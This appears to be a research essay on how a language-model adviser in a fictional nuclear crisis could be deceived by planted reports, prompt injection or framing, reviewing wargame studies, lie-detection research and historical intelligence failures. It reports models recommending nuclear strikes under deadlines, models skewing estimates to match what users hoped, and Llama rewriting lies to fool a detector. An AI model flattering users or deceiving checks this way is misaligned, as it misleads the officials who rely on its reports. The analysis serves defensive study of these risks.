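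A win rate also depends on the opponent, so the level of escalation is a better guide to what a model might advise. Payne recorded the highest escalation score GPT-5.2 reached in each game. Without a deadline, the median was 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it was 900, between the scores for threatening to destroy cities and for giving a final warning before doing so. In the last turn of a 15-turn contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory. It wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", chose a tactical nuclear strike, and won.

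Twelve games is a small sample. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would still fall among the eight deadline games about 3% of the time. A bigger problem is that Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical ones, and he accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. In one deadline scenario he warned the model that hesitation meant annihilation, and in another that its opponent meant to overthrow its government. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 stayed restrained under the first warning when no deadline applied, which would suggest that the deadline itself matters, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

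Teskia could put a deadline into the adviser's context without lying or hiding anything, simply by announcing that it will close the strait at noon on day 6. But Payne's simulated games ended at the deadline, so a losing model faced no later consequences, whereas Orvana will still exist on day 7 and will face the consequences of its actions. Payne's result therefore probably overstates the effect of an ordinary ultimatum.

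In the scenario about the overthrow of its government, GPT-5.2 wrote on turn 13 that the framing and time pressure could bias it towards worst-case interpretations. Despite this warning, on turn 19 of the same scenario, against the same opponent, it chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes.

### The two 95% figures

Payne reports two different figures of 95%. In 95% of games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. He also reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95% of games, defined as a player taking an action that scores 450 or more. A tactical nuclear strike scores 450, but a threat to destroy cities scores 850, so a game could count as nuclear use if a player only made the threat. Payne notes three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with actual use may be below 95%.

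Neither figure refers to all-out nuclear war, which happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the simulation's random accidents escalated it to all-out war. The rules rewarded the side that escalated further, so all these rates are a poor guide to how often an adviser would recommend nuclear use.

### One question, several answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action for a state in each of 151 short scenarios, a role closer to that of Orvana's adviser. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options that ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the country the model was advising, added framing sentences to some versions, and put every prompt to each model five times.

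Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers on escalation recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these recommended threats, and every model recommended using the weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers.

Jensen and colleagues tested framing by adding one sentence saying the situation endangered the state's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The choice of country made a bigger difference. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

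The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 42%.

This variation could hide the effect of a planted sentence. Suppose an adviser recommends a nuclear threat in 10% of clean runs, and a planted sentence raises this to 18%. That increase is about as large as the biggest change the framing produced. A researcher would need about 290 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and an officer who asked the question twice would have almost no chance of noticing it.

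These rates are hard to apply to real advice because the multiple-choice format left out some options a careful adviser might most want to recommend, such as consulting an ally or waiting for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. The researchers also did not put the questions to human experts, whose answers might have varied just as much.

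### The language a model reasons in

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) kept the crisis the same and changed the language. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, and it stated that the state's leaders expected to win. Each model answered 30 times in each language from a losing, a tied and a winning position.

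| Model and position | Recommended a launch, English prompt | Recommended a launch, Japanese prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% |

The three Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 were more restrained in at least some positions when the prompts were in Japanese. The other five models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so subtle differences in its Japanese might explain part of the effect in the Claude models, though Gemini Pro 3.1, which did not translate them, also became more restrained.

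In a second experiment, Touchent varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the winning position. With an English prompt, the model recommended a launch in 93% of runs when instructed to reason in English and in 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, the rate was 80%, which is too close to 93% to establish an effect of prompt language.

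This limits what an adversary could achieve by choosing a language. Teskia chooses the language of its own statements, but Orvana's developers can tell the adviser which language to reason in. Teskia would need a successful prompt injection to override that instruction.

In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs from the winning position when it had no instruction about reasoning. Telling it to do all its thinking and analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, although the prompt was already in English and the crisis was unchanged. The description of the task also mattered. Claude Sonnet was among the models that refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game so that all nine models would take part.

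### GPT-5.2 in three studies

All three studies tested GPT-5.2, which allows a rough comparison of their set-ups.

| Setting | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Payne, no deadline | Took an action scoring 450 or more in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Took such an action in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues, five options | Recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers |
| Touchent, English prompts | Recommended a launch in every run, even when already winning |

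The measures differ, but such a wide range suggests that the model does not have one fixed level of restraint. The most likely explanation is that the rules differed. Payne's deadline games and Touchent's contest both had a final turn, a clear way to win and a reward for escalating. Jensen and colleagues described a situation and asked for a recommendation, with no score to maximise. Adding two alarming sentences to their prompts shifted GPT-5.2's answers by only about four points.

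This suggests that Orvana's own developers could distort the advice more than Teskia could with a few sentences. Telling the adviser that its job is to help Orvana prevail in the strait might bring its behaviour closer to the results in the table's last row. A real adviser would also have its own tools and document feeds, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately.

### Hints about the desired answer

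Short additions to a prompt can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues. Asking the model to write down some thoughts on de-escalation before it acted took fewer than 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800, and cut the average escalation score by 57%. Asking it to balance its goals against the risk of provoking the other side cut the score by 28%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, cut it by up to 48%.

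Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because users can control the models' tendency to escalate so easily. But their result also shows how little text it takes to change a model's behaviour. They put that text in the model's instructions, which an adversary normally couldn't access, and they tested only one model, with ten runs of each version. The request for de-escalation was also unrelated to the evidence, so it might have reduced escalation just as much if an attack had been on its way.

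A user can bias a model without giving it any instruction about escalation. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models invented data on hospital prices, in which mergers had raised prices by a known amount. They used the same data with three prompts. One asked the model to determine the effect, another said the user wanted to show that prices had risen, and the third said the user wanted to show that they had not. The models that answered the neutral prompt most accurately often changed their estimates most when the user wanted to find no rise. Under that prompt, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects.

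Some of this may come from following the user's instructions, since "I want to show" can reasonably mean "help me argue". Allen and Peterson reply that a model could present the user's case sympathetically without changing its estimate. Their main measure of stability is a little fragile because it divides each change by the neutral estimate. For an accurate model, that estimate is close to zero in the three hospital departments where prices had not really risen, so a trivial change there can look large. But the overall estimates also fell, so the finding doesn't depend only on that measure.

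The hint in this experiment came from the user. In Orvana the user is a loyal officer, but Teskia could still influence him. If a week of its public statements persuaded him that the activity at Halm was an exercise, he might ask the adviser to help him explain to the president why there was no cause for alarm. The adviser could then lean towards his view even if it gave Teskia's statements no weight.

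### Who would want a false alarm?

A third country that stood to gain from a war between Orvana and Teskia would want a false alarm, and a faction that favoured war in either state might want one too. Teskia's government would usually fear a false alarm, because a frightened Orvana might strike first. It might still exaggerate its readiness to fight in the hope that Orvana would back down. Payne's games give little support to that plan, at least when models make the decisions. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time.

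One of Payne's scenarios opened with something very like a false alarm. The model was told that intelligence agencies had high confidence that the enemy was in the final stages of preparing a nuclear strike, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. No attack was under way, because neither model had moved yet. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn, citing the closing window for pre-emption and its opponent's repeated nuclear warnings.

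Given the same opening in a game against Gemini, Claude sent its forces back to their pre-crisis positions. It reasoned that confidence in the intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps", a phrase from the background file on its opponent. Claude later escalated and won. The caveat about gaps, similar to the one that Orvana's staff left out when they summarised report 614, may explain why Claude responded differently to the opening, but two games between different models can't establish that. The models also had no other documents to check the warning against.

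### Who would want false reassurance?

A government planning a surprise attack, or hoping to seize the strait before Orvana could respond, would want its opponent to be falsely reassured. Payne's games include an example of how such reassurance might arise. In the first 18 turns of one game, GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it did. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose tactical nuclear strikes, which a random accident turned into all-out war. Payne can't tell whether GPT-5.2 had planned the surprise.

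Teskia could do the same deliberately without planting any document, and every record the adviser consulted would be accurate. Fuelling is a useful warning sign because Teskian launchers took on fuel in only two of the last nine exercises. If Teskia had fuelled them in all nine, fuelling would be as likely during an exercise as before a real launch, and a true report of it would leave the chance of a launch at the staff's starting figure of 5%.

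An adviser can't protect Orvana just by distrusting Teskia's reassurances. If the exercise is genuine, Teskia's leaders have good reason to say so publicly and often, in much the same words that leaders hiding an attack would use. Discounting all such statements would push Orvana towards a war that neither government wanted.

Most of this research measures escalation, which can make restraint look like resistance to manipulation. An adviser that always recommended waiting would never choose a nuclear option in the benchmark, but Teskia could rely on it to wait. In Payne's open-ended games, for example, GPT-5.2's rivals learned to expect restraint from it and took its territory.

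There is less evidence about steering advice in the reassuring direction. The closest parallel is probably Allen and Peterson's finding that models played down a real effect when the user hoped to find none. Wan and colleagues' MisBelief study doesn't provide this evidence, because they did not report how often the changed advice was riskier.

### From sensitivity to deception

In Payne's games and in Elbaum and Panter's, the models acted as national leaders, and no official could question or overrule them. Touchent asked models for advice, as did Jensen and colleagues, but nobody had to decide whether to follow it.

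An adviser can also be sensitive to framing without being deceived. The deadlines and threats in these experiments were mostly part of the rules, and a good adviser should change its recommendation when its state's survival is at stake. To demonstrate deception, researchers would have to show that the adviser's recommendations had moved away from what the real situation called for.

None of the five studies tests how a deceptive document changes a model's advice in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues say that few nuclear evaluations of language models exist, and they discuss two, Payne's and Touchent's.

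The two versions of the Orvanan crisis suggest how such an experiment could work. Researchers would write one file of documents in which the exercise is genuine and another in which the attack is real. They would run the adviser many times on each file, with and without planted material. If the planted material caused false alarm, the adviser would recommend raising the alert level more often on the first file; if it caused false reassurance, the adviser would do so less often on the second. Adding a true report of similar length and style to each file would show whether the adviser still responded to good evidence.

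## Are language models easier to deceive than human staff?

Orvana's president had human staff before she had a language model, and Teskia could deceive them too. Before getting rid of the model because planted reports mislead it, she would need to know how much the same reports would have misled her staff without it.

### Measuring amplification

Amplification means that the same planted material shifts officials' beliefs further when they have an adviser than when human staff work alone. It can be measured as the shift with the adviser divided by the shift with staff alone. Suppose Orvana's officials would put the chance of a Teskian attack at 20% if they had only genuine documents, and someone then plants a false report about Halm. With human staff alone, the officials raise their estimate to 30%, a shift of 10 points. With the adviser, they raise it to 45%, a shift of 25 points, so amplification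 is 25 ÷ 10, or 2.5. A value of 1 would mean that the adviser made no difference, and a value below 1 would mean that it protected the officials. The same calculation applies to false reassurance, which lowers the estimate.

The amplification ratio can be large even when the effects are trivial. If the planted report shifted beliefs by one point with the adviser and a tenth of a point without it, the ratio would be 10, but neither shift would matter much. Anyone who measures amplification should therefore publish both shifts.

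The ratio also ignores how officials react to true reports. These invented figures show why that matters:

| Who briefs the officials | Shift after a planted report | Shift after a true report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human staff alone | 10 points | 20 points |
| Staff with a credulous adviser | 25 points | 50 points |
| Staff with a suspicious adviser | 2 points | 4 points |

In every row, a true report moves officials exactly twice as far as a planted one, so neither adviser changes how well officials tell the two apart. The suspicious adviser looks much safer only when judged on planted reports alone, with an amplification of 0.2 instead of 2.5. If the reports warn of an attack, the credulous adviser makes a false alarm more likely, and the suspicious one makes officials more likely to miss a real attack.

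Some models are this suspicious in some settings. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, describes an experiment in which a model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. At those rates, if 50 of Orvana's 1,000 daily documents were false, the model would catch about 43 of them but also reject about 765 of the 950 true ones.

### The Soviet search for signs of an attack

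Human staff have made serious mistakes about attacks and weapons, sometimes without anyone lying to them. Between 1981 and 1989, the Soviet KGB and the East German Stasi looked for signs that the West was about to launch a nuclear first strike, although the West was not planning one. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes this effort, which the agencies called RYaN, from the Russian for a nuclear missile attack.

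Moscow gave its officers abroad lists of things to watch, such as how many windows were lit at night in defence ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later said that he and his colleagues reported alarming signs that they themselves did not believe. Moscow had asked for such signs, and challenging its assessment could damage an officer's career. The reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fears, and Moscow asked for more.

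The KGB also set up a unit to run a computer program called VRYAN. According to a declassified report by the PFIAB, a board that advised the US President on intelligence, the program was supposed to "objectively measure the correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, and to warn if Soviet strength fell so low that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the report's description of a database with more than 40,000 weighted elements. Such a calculation cannot restore doubts that an officer has left out, though it can look more neutral than one officer's opinion.

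Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, finds hints in Stasi records that both the KGB and the Stasi worried about a lack of "clear-headedness" over RYaN. The same records show that the KGB received funding for 300 new posts to monitor and report on a possible first strike, and staff in those posts had little reason to conclude there was nothing to find. In August 1984 the two services were still discussing a new system for detecting preparations for war, according to a Stasi (1984) note of the meeting.

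Some Western observers dismissed the Soviet alert as a propaganda tactic, but a study published by the CIA (1997) concluded that genuine fear was closer to the truth. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the situation became. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, US officers saw evidence that some Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. They did nothing in response, which the National Security Archive credits with reducing the risk.

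The failure in RYaN was institutional. No adversary had planted false information. The officers who wrote the reports often judged the situation correctly in private, but the KGB collected their alarming observations and gave them good reasons not to report what they thought.

### Egypt's exercises and Iraq's laboratories

Egypt falsely reassured Israel in 1973, mostly through real actions taken in public. Its army held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal. In the spring, Israel took costly precautions against a possible war, and no attack came. When Egyptian forces gathered again that autumn, Egypt called it another exercise and sent some reservists home shortly before attacking with Syria on 6 October.

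Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Analysts interpreted the build-up to fit this assumption. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence lieutenant, wrote in the days before the attack that the exercise might be cover for a war, but his superior did not pass on his papers. The night before the attack, a well-placed Egyptian named Ashraf Marwan warned Israel that war would begin the next day. (Some Israelis later suspected him of working for both sides.) The available sources had pointed the right way, so the main failure was in the analysis, and the institution made it worse by holding back a junior officer's dissent.

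The defector known as Curveball lied that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, and analysts gave his story too much weight because it fitted what most of them already believed about Iraq. Intelligence agencies also mishandled warnings about their sources. Some CIA officers had doubts about Curveball that never reached Colin Powell. The Defense Intelligence Agency labelled another source on the laboratories a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and Powell relied on it in his speech in February 2003.

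A language model would probably have affected each case differently. In Moscow, it would have summarised the alarming reports faithfully, without the officers' doubts. In Israel, a search of past exercises would have supported the wrong conclusion, although it might also have turned up Siman-Tov's papers if someone had filed them where the model could search. A model is most likely to have helped in the Iraqi case, because a computer can easily match a source against a list of known fabricators, but someone would still have had to give it both records.

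### How well people and models detect lies

History shows how human staff can fail, but not how often. Psychologists have measured how well people recognise a lie when they hear or read one, which is a narrower question. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so with equal numbers of each they would have called 57% of the statements true.

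Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. Researchers usually measure it as the share of statements that a judge calls true when half of them are lies. Outside the laboratory it is often sensible, because most of what people tell each other is honest.

The claim that models are more gullible than people rests largely on Markowitz and Hancock's *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (2024). They collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and early chatbots. The people judged 59–64% of statements true, depending on how they were asked, and the models 67–99%. GPT-4 also didn't suspect deception unless it was asked whether a statement was honest. This is worrying in a crisis, because officers will usually ask a model what the reports contain, not whether their sources are lying.

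Later studies have weakened the general claim. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using three different prompts. In the main comparison, three models that reason step by step called 59.33% of the reviews true, compared with 71.00% for three that do not. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people, but 59.33% is at the bottom of the human range in the 2024 study. Individual models also varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called only 44.83% of the reviews true and GPT-4.1 called 90.83% true, while DeepSeek's reasoning model was more truth-biased than its non-reasoning one.

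The subject of the statements can reverse the bias. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, including the one in which the model was very suspicious. The model tended to believe people talking about their friends and to disbelieve people being interrogated about cheating. Its best accuracy, 57.7%, was on the statements about friends.

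In a larger study, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 judgements from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average.

| Judges | Statements called true |
| --- | --- |
| People, Bond and DePaulo | 57% |
| People, Markowitz and Hancock | 59–64% |
| Early chatbots, Markowitz and Hancock | 67–99% |
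| Non-reasoning models, Barkett and colleagues | 71.00% |
| Reasoning models, Barkett and colleagues | 59.33% |
| Four models, Markowitz and Levine, 2026 | 58.3% |

In the 2026 study, the researchers also described one of seven psychological theories of deception to the model before it judged each statement. Models called only 32.2% of statements true when given the theory that honest people offer details others could check, and 88.1% when given Levine's own theory that people believe each other by default. Accuracy varied much less, from 50.9% with the worst theory to 58.8% with the best. Letting the models search the academic literature behind each theory made no difference to accuracy.

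Models are not consistently more or less truth-biased than people. Orvana's developers could make the adviser trusting or suspicious by giving it a short description of how liars behave. But this would mostly move it between the credulous and suspicious rows of the invented table, without making it much better at telling false reports from true ones.

### Programs trained to find lies

Programs trained specifically to detect lies do better than untrained people or general-purpose models. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of this work and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Language models have not improved on that accuracy.

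Much of this success may not carry over to a crisis. Only 12.46% of the reports in the review used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and fewer than a quarter of the programs were tested on independent data. If 90% of the statements belonged to one class, the average program would be right 83.6% of the time, less than the 90% achieved by always guessing the more common class. In Orvana, where most documents are presumably honest, believing everything might be more accurate overall than using the average lie detector, even though it would miss every planted document.

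Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, question whether lies leave any reliable trace in writing. They asked people to argue for statements and recorded whether each writer believed the statement. Programs that did well on older collections of lies did little better than chance on these arguments. The researchers suspect that the programs had learned quirks of how each collection was made. The language models often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty, which doesn't help when a liar's facts are correct. Using larger models did not solve the problem.

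### Rewriting a lie

A deceiver can also revise a text until it passes. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to rewrite short personal stories so that a trained lie detector would misjudge them. Each had up to ten tries per story and saw the detector's verdict after each attempt. The analysis covered 501 series of attempts, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

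| Goal of the rewriting | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look false | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The experiment shows who is better at deceiving one particular program. Neither a language model nor an intelligence analyst was the target, so it doesn't show which of them is easier to deceive. The results suggest that Teskia could cheaply use a language model to polish a false report. If it wanted a true report of its preparations to look invented, human writers would be more useful, at least against this kind of detector.

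Deliberate polishing may not be necessary. When Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed after a single rewrite. Some might have passed anyway, because the team had chosen only stories that the detector had judged correctly and confidently, and such extreme scores tend to move back towards the average. Still, an ally who summarised report 614 could unintentionally remove any clues to deception in its wording.

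### Why lie detection is not intelligence assessment

An analyst who doubted report 614 would ask how the cousin could have seen the lorries, whether he had been right before, and whether anything else confirmed his account. She would spend little time on the report's prose. Markowitz and Levine (2026) note that evidence and confessions are the two best ways to detect deception, and that their experiments, like most in this field, provided neither. A score of 54% is therefore weak evidence of how well a human staff would detect deception with files, satellite photographs and a telephone, or how well a model would if it could search 1,000 documents.

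Even a perfect lie detector would miss a staged event, such as empty lorries at Halm or the Egyptian exercises, because the people who report it are honest.

Experiments that test whether a model can be misled about facts are closer to the adviser's job. *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024) found that more capable models were slightly better at resisting deception by other models. In the MisBelief results, by contrast, GPT-5 was no safer than much weaker models. A University of Arizona article by Kelley, *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, describes a test of seven older models, all of which were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics. People are probably also more susceptible on such topics, but these studies did not give human staff the same material.

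### Why an adviser might amplify deception more

Offices that use the same model may make the same mistake. Suppose five analysts in different agencies each have a 30% chance of believing a planted report and judge it independently. The chance that at least three of them believe it is about 16%. If all five instead rely on one model that has a 30% chance of accepting the report, and they all get the same answer, the chance rises to 30%. If the model accepted it, the president would hear five agencies agree and might take this as strong confirmation.

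This calculation exaggerates the contrast. Human analysts read the same cables and can share assumptions, as Israeli analysts did in 1973, while a model can give different answers to different offices. But a government can hire analysts with different backgrounds, whereas only a few companies supply the most capable models. Buying from several of them may not be enough, since the prompt-injection competition found attacks that worked on many models. It is less clear whether the same fabricated evidence would deceive different models as easily.

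Speed is another reason. Human staff might never notice report 614, or might take hours to do so, and in that time someone could telephone the officer who wrote it. The adviser can find it within seconds, and the lorries appear in the noon briefing before anyone has checked them. The planted report then affects officials who would otherwise have decided without it.

Teskia can also test a false report on a copy of the model, as it could a prompt injection, but it cannot test one on Orvana's analysts. Practice helped in the rewriting experiment, where Llama got 53.8% of the lies past the detector on its first attempt and 90.6% when allowed up to ten attempts with feedback. However, Llama practiced against the same detector that the researchers scored, and practice on a similar model would probably help less.

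Human staff are also somewhat vulnerable to rehearsal. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe how propagandists could test messages on simulated audiences, and cite evidence that models and people rate the persuasiveness of texts fairly similarly. They also note that advertisers and governments were refining persuasion long before language models, so the models may add little. Rehearsal is a greater threat to a language-model adviser because Teskia could practise on a nearly identical copy of it, whereas a simulated analyst only roughly imitates a real one.

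### Why an adviser might amplify deception less

A model can compare far more documents than a tired officer. A model with a current list of office-holders could have caught the wrong minister's name in the invented Israeli threat that fooled Pakistan's defence minister. It could also check whether other reports mentioned lorries on the road to Halm. This advantage depends on the design. Orvana's adviser reads only 20 passages per search, so it would have to search repeatedly to make such comparisons. It also can't check a claim that appears in only one report.

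A model also has no career to put at risk when it contradicts a general. The KGB officers in London and Siman-Tov's superior both worked in organisations where a dissenting report could be unwelcome. However, developers train models to satisfy their users, and in the hospital experiment several models played down a real effect when the user hoped to find none. This training could recreate the pressure to agree. If frightened officers write the reports a model reads, they will still include only what they think is safe.

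A model is also much easier to audit. Orvana's staff could give it the day's documents with and without report 614, repeat the test 100 times, and see how much the report affected its answer, though this wouldn't show whether the report was true. A human analyst can't forget a report and judge the crisis again. Her memory of why she believed something may also be unreliable, though a model's written explanation may be no better.

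On present evidence, the case for greater amplification rests more on how governments would use the models than on the models being unusually easy to deceive. When a current model and a person each judge a single statement, they seem about equally bad at spotting lies. Such a comparison would not show the effects of shared errors or rehearsal, however many statements it included.

### The missing experiment

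No published experiment has given the same planted crisis file to human staff alone, a model alone, and both together. The two closest studies each cover one part of the problem.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 participants statements about events such as car accidents, together with the verdicts of an invented lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. People followed the accurate detector more, but they were more likely to reject its verdict as its confidence rose, especially when the verdict was that someone had lied. Their final judgements were no better than the detector's and sometimes worse. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment in which a program was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could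 overrule it.

An adviser might therefore correctly warn that report 614 looks planted, and the staff might ignore the warning. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people avoid confident accusations partly because calling someone a liar has social consequences. Those consequences may be milder for an analyst who doubts a document from an unknown source. Either way, we would not have predicted the result by testing the people and the model separately.

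In experiments with 2,724 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*) had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version with its safeguards removed was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it, and the standard version had very similar effects. Participants also rated the model more positively when it argued for the conspiracy. But the researchers had told the model to mislead people, so it was more like an adviser after a successful prompt injection than one that has accepted a false report. They also did not compare it with a human persuader.

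To measure how much a language-model adviser amplifies deception, researchers could write a crisis file and add planted reports to a second copy. Teams of officials, some with the adviser and some without, would each get one of the files and the same amount of time to estimate the chance of an attack. The difference between the estimates for the two files is the shift caused by the planted reports. Amplification is the shift for teams with the adviser divided by the shift for teams without it. Running the model alone would help explain the result. If its estimate shifted by 40 points but those of teams that used it shifted by only 15, the staff would be correcting most of its mistakes. A third copy, with a true report in place of the planted ones, would show whether the teams still responded to good evidence.

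The main obstacle is the number of people the experiment would need. Suppose that estimates from teams with the same file have a standard deviation of about 20 points. Researchers would then need about 56 teams in each of four groups, or 224 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between shifts of 25 and 10 points at the 5% significance level. The third copy would add two groups and bring the total to 336 teams, or about 1,000 people if each team has three members. Each team could judge several unrelated crises to reduce that number, but a team that discovered a planted report in one crisis would be looking for another in the next.

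## Would officials notice manipulated advice?

Staff can correct an adviser's mistakes only if they notice them. To notice a planted claim, they usually have to find out where it came from, and a briefing loses much of that information before it reaches a leader.

### From the cousin to the president

Suppose report 614 carried two notes. The officer who wrote it warned that the source had exaggerated before, and an analyst objected that the lorries might be carrying heating oil. The story then reaches the president in these steps:

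| Step | Wording | What has disappeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cousin's account | "Some lorries went in after dark. Tankers, I think." | Nothing yet |
| Report 614 | A source's cousin saw fuel lorries enter Halm overnight | The cousin's "I think" |
| Retrieved passage | Fuel lorries entered Halm overnight | The cousin, the warning about the source and the analyst's objection |
| Adviser's answer | Launchers at Halm took on fuel overnight, which is unusual for an exercise | The difference between fuel entering a base and fuel entering a missile |
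| President's page | Teskia is fuelling missiles at Halm | The comparison with past exercises |

The biggest loss happens at retrieval, before the model writes anything. A sentence about fuel at Halm closely matches a question about a missile launch, but a note that the source exaggerates doesn't. The retrieval system may therefore add the claim to the model's context without the note that qualifies it. The model would then omit this doubt even if it repeated every doubt in its context.

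Human staffs also leave out doubts when they summarize intelligence. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies released a shorter, public version of their secret estimate of Iraq's weapons. A Senate inquiry later found that the public version left out phrases such as "we judge" and did not name the agencies that disagreed.

No published study seems to have measured how many doubts remain when a model summarises intelligence reports. But if each of the four hand-offs in the table preserved a particular doubt 80% of the time, the president would see it only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

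### Approving a decision without seeing the evidence

Officials in Orvana can keep their promise of human control without any of them opening report 614. The president approves a course of action, and the staff officer approves the wording of one page. The officer who asked the adviser the question could open the report, but he may not, because he already has a sensible answer with a citation and has several more questions to ask.

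In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, slides for a Pugwash meeting, Lin (2025) asks what "in the loop" means if the US President's only source of information is screens driven by GPT. A real president could telephone a general, but that would help only if the general had some other source, and he might have read a summary from the same system.

A missing item is harder to notice than a false one. If an injected instruction has made the adviser leave out report 614, an officer can check every citation in the briefing and find that each one supports the text. If the officer then fails to act because the adviser gave no alert, researchers call the mistake an error of omission. Following a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission. The experiments on military decisions described below measure only errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about an adviser that leaves things out.

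### Experiments with a mistaken machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest of these experiments, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

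Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, the officials most at risk may be those who use a chatbot every day without knowing much about how it fails.

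These figures include people who sensibly changed a wrong answer after good advice, so they are not rates of automation bias. The participants were members of the public, working alone on a task that Horowitz and Kahn compare to the work of fairly junior military personnel. A crisis staff has more time to think, and its members can argue with each other and telephone other people.

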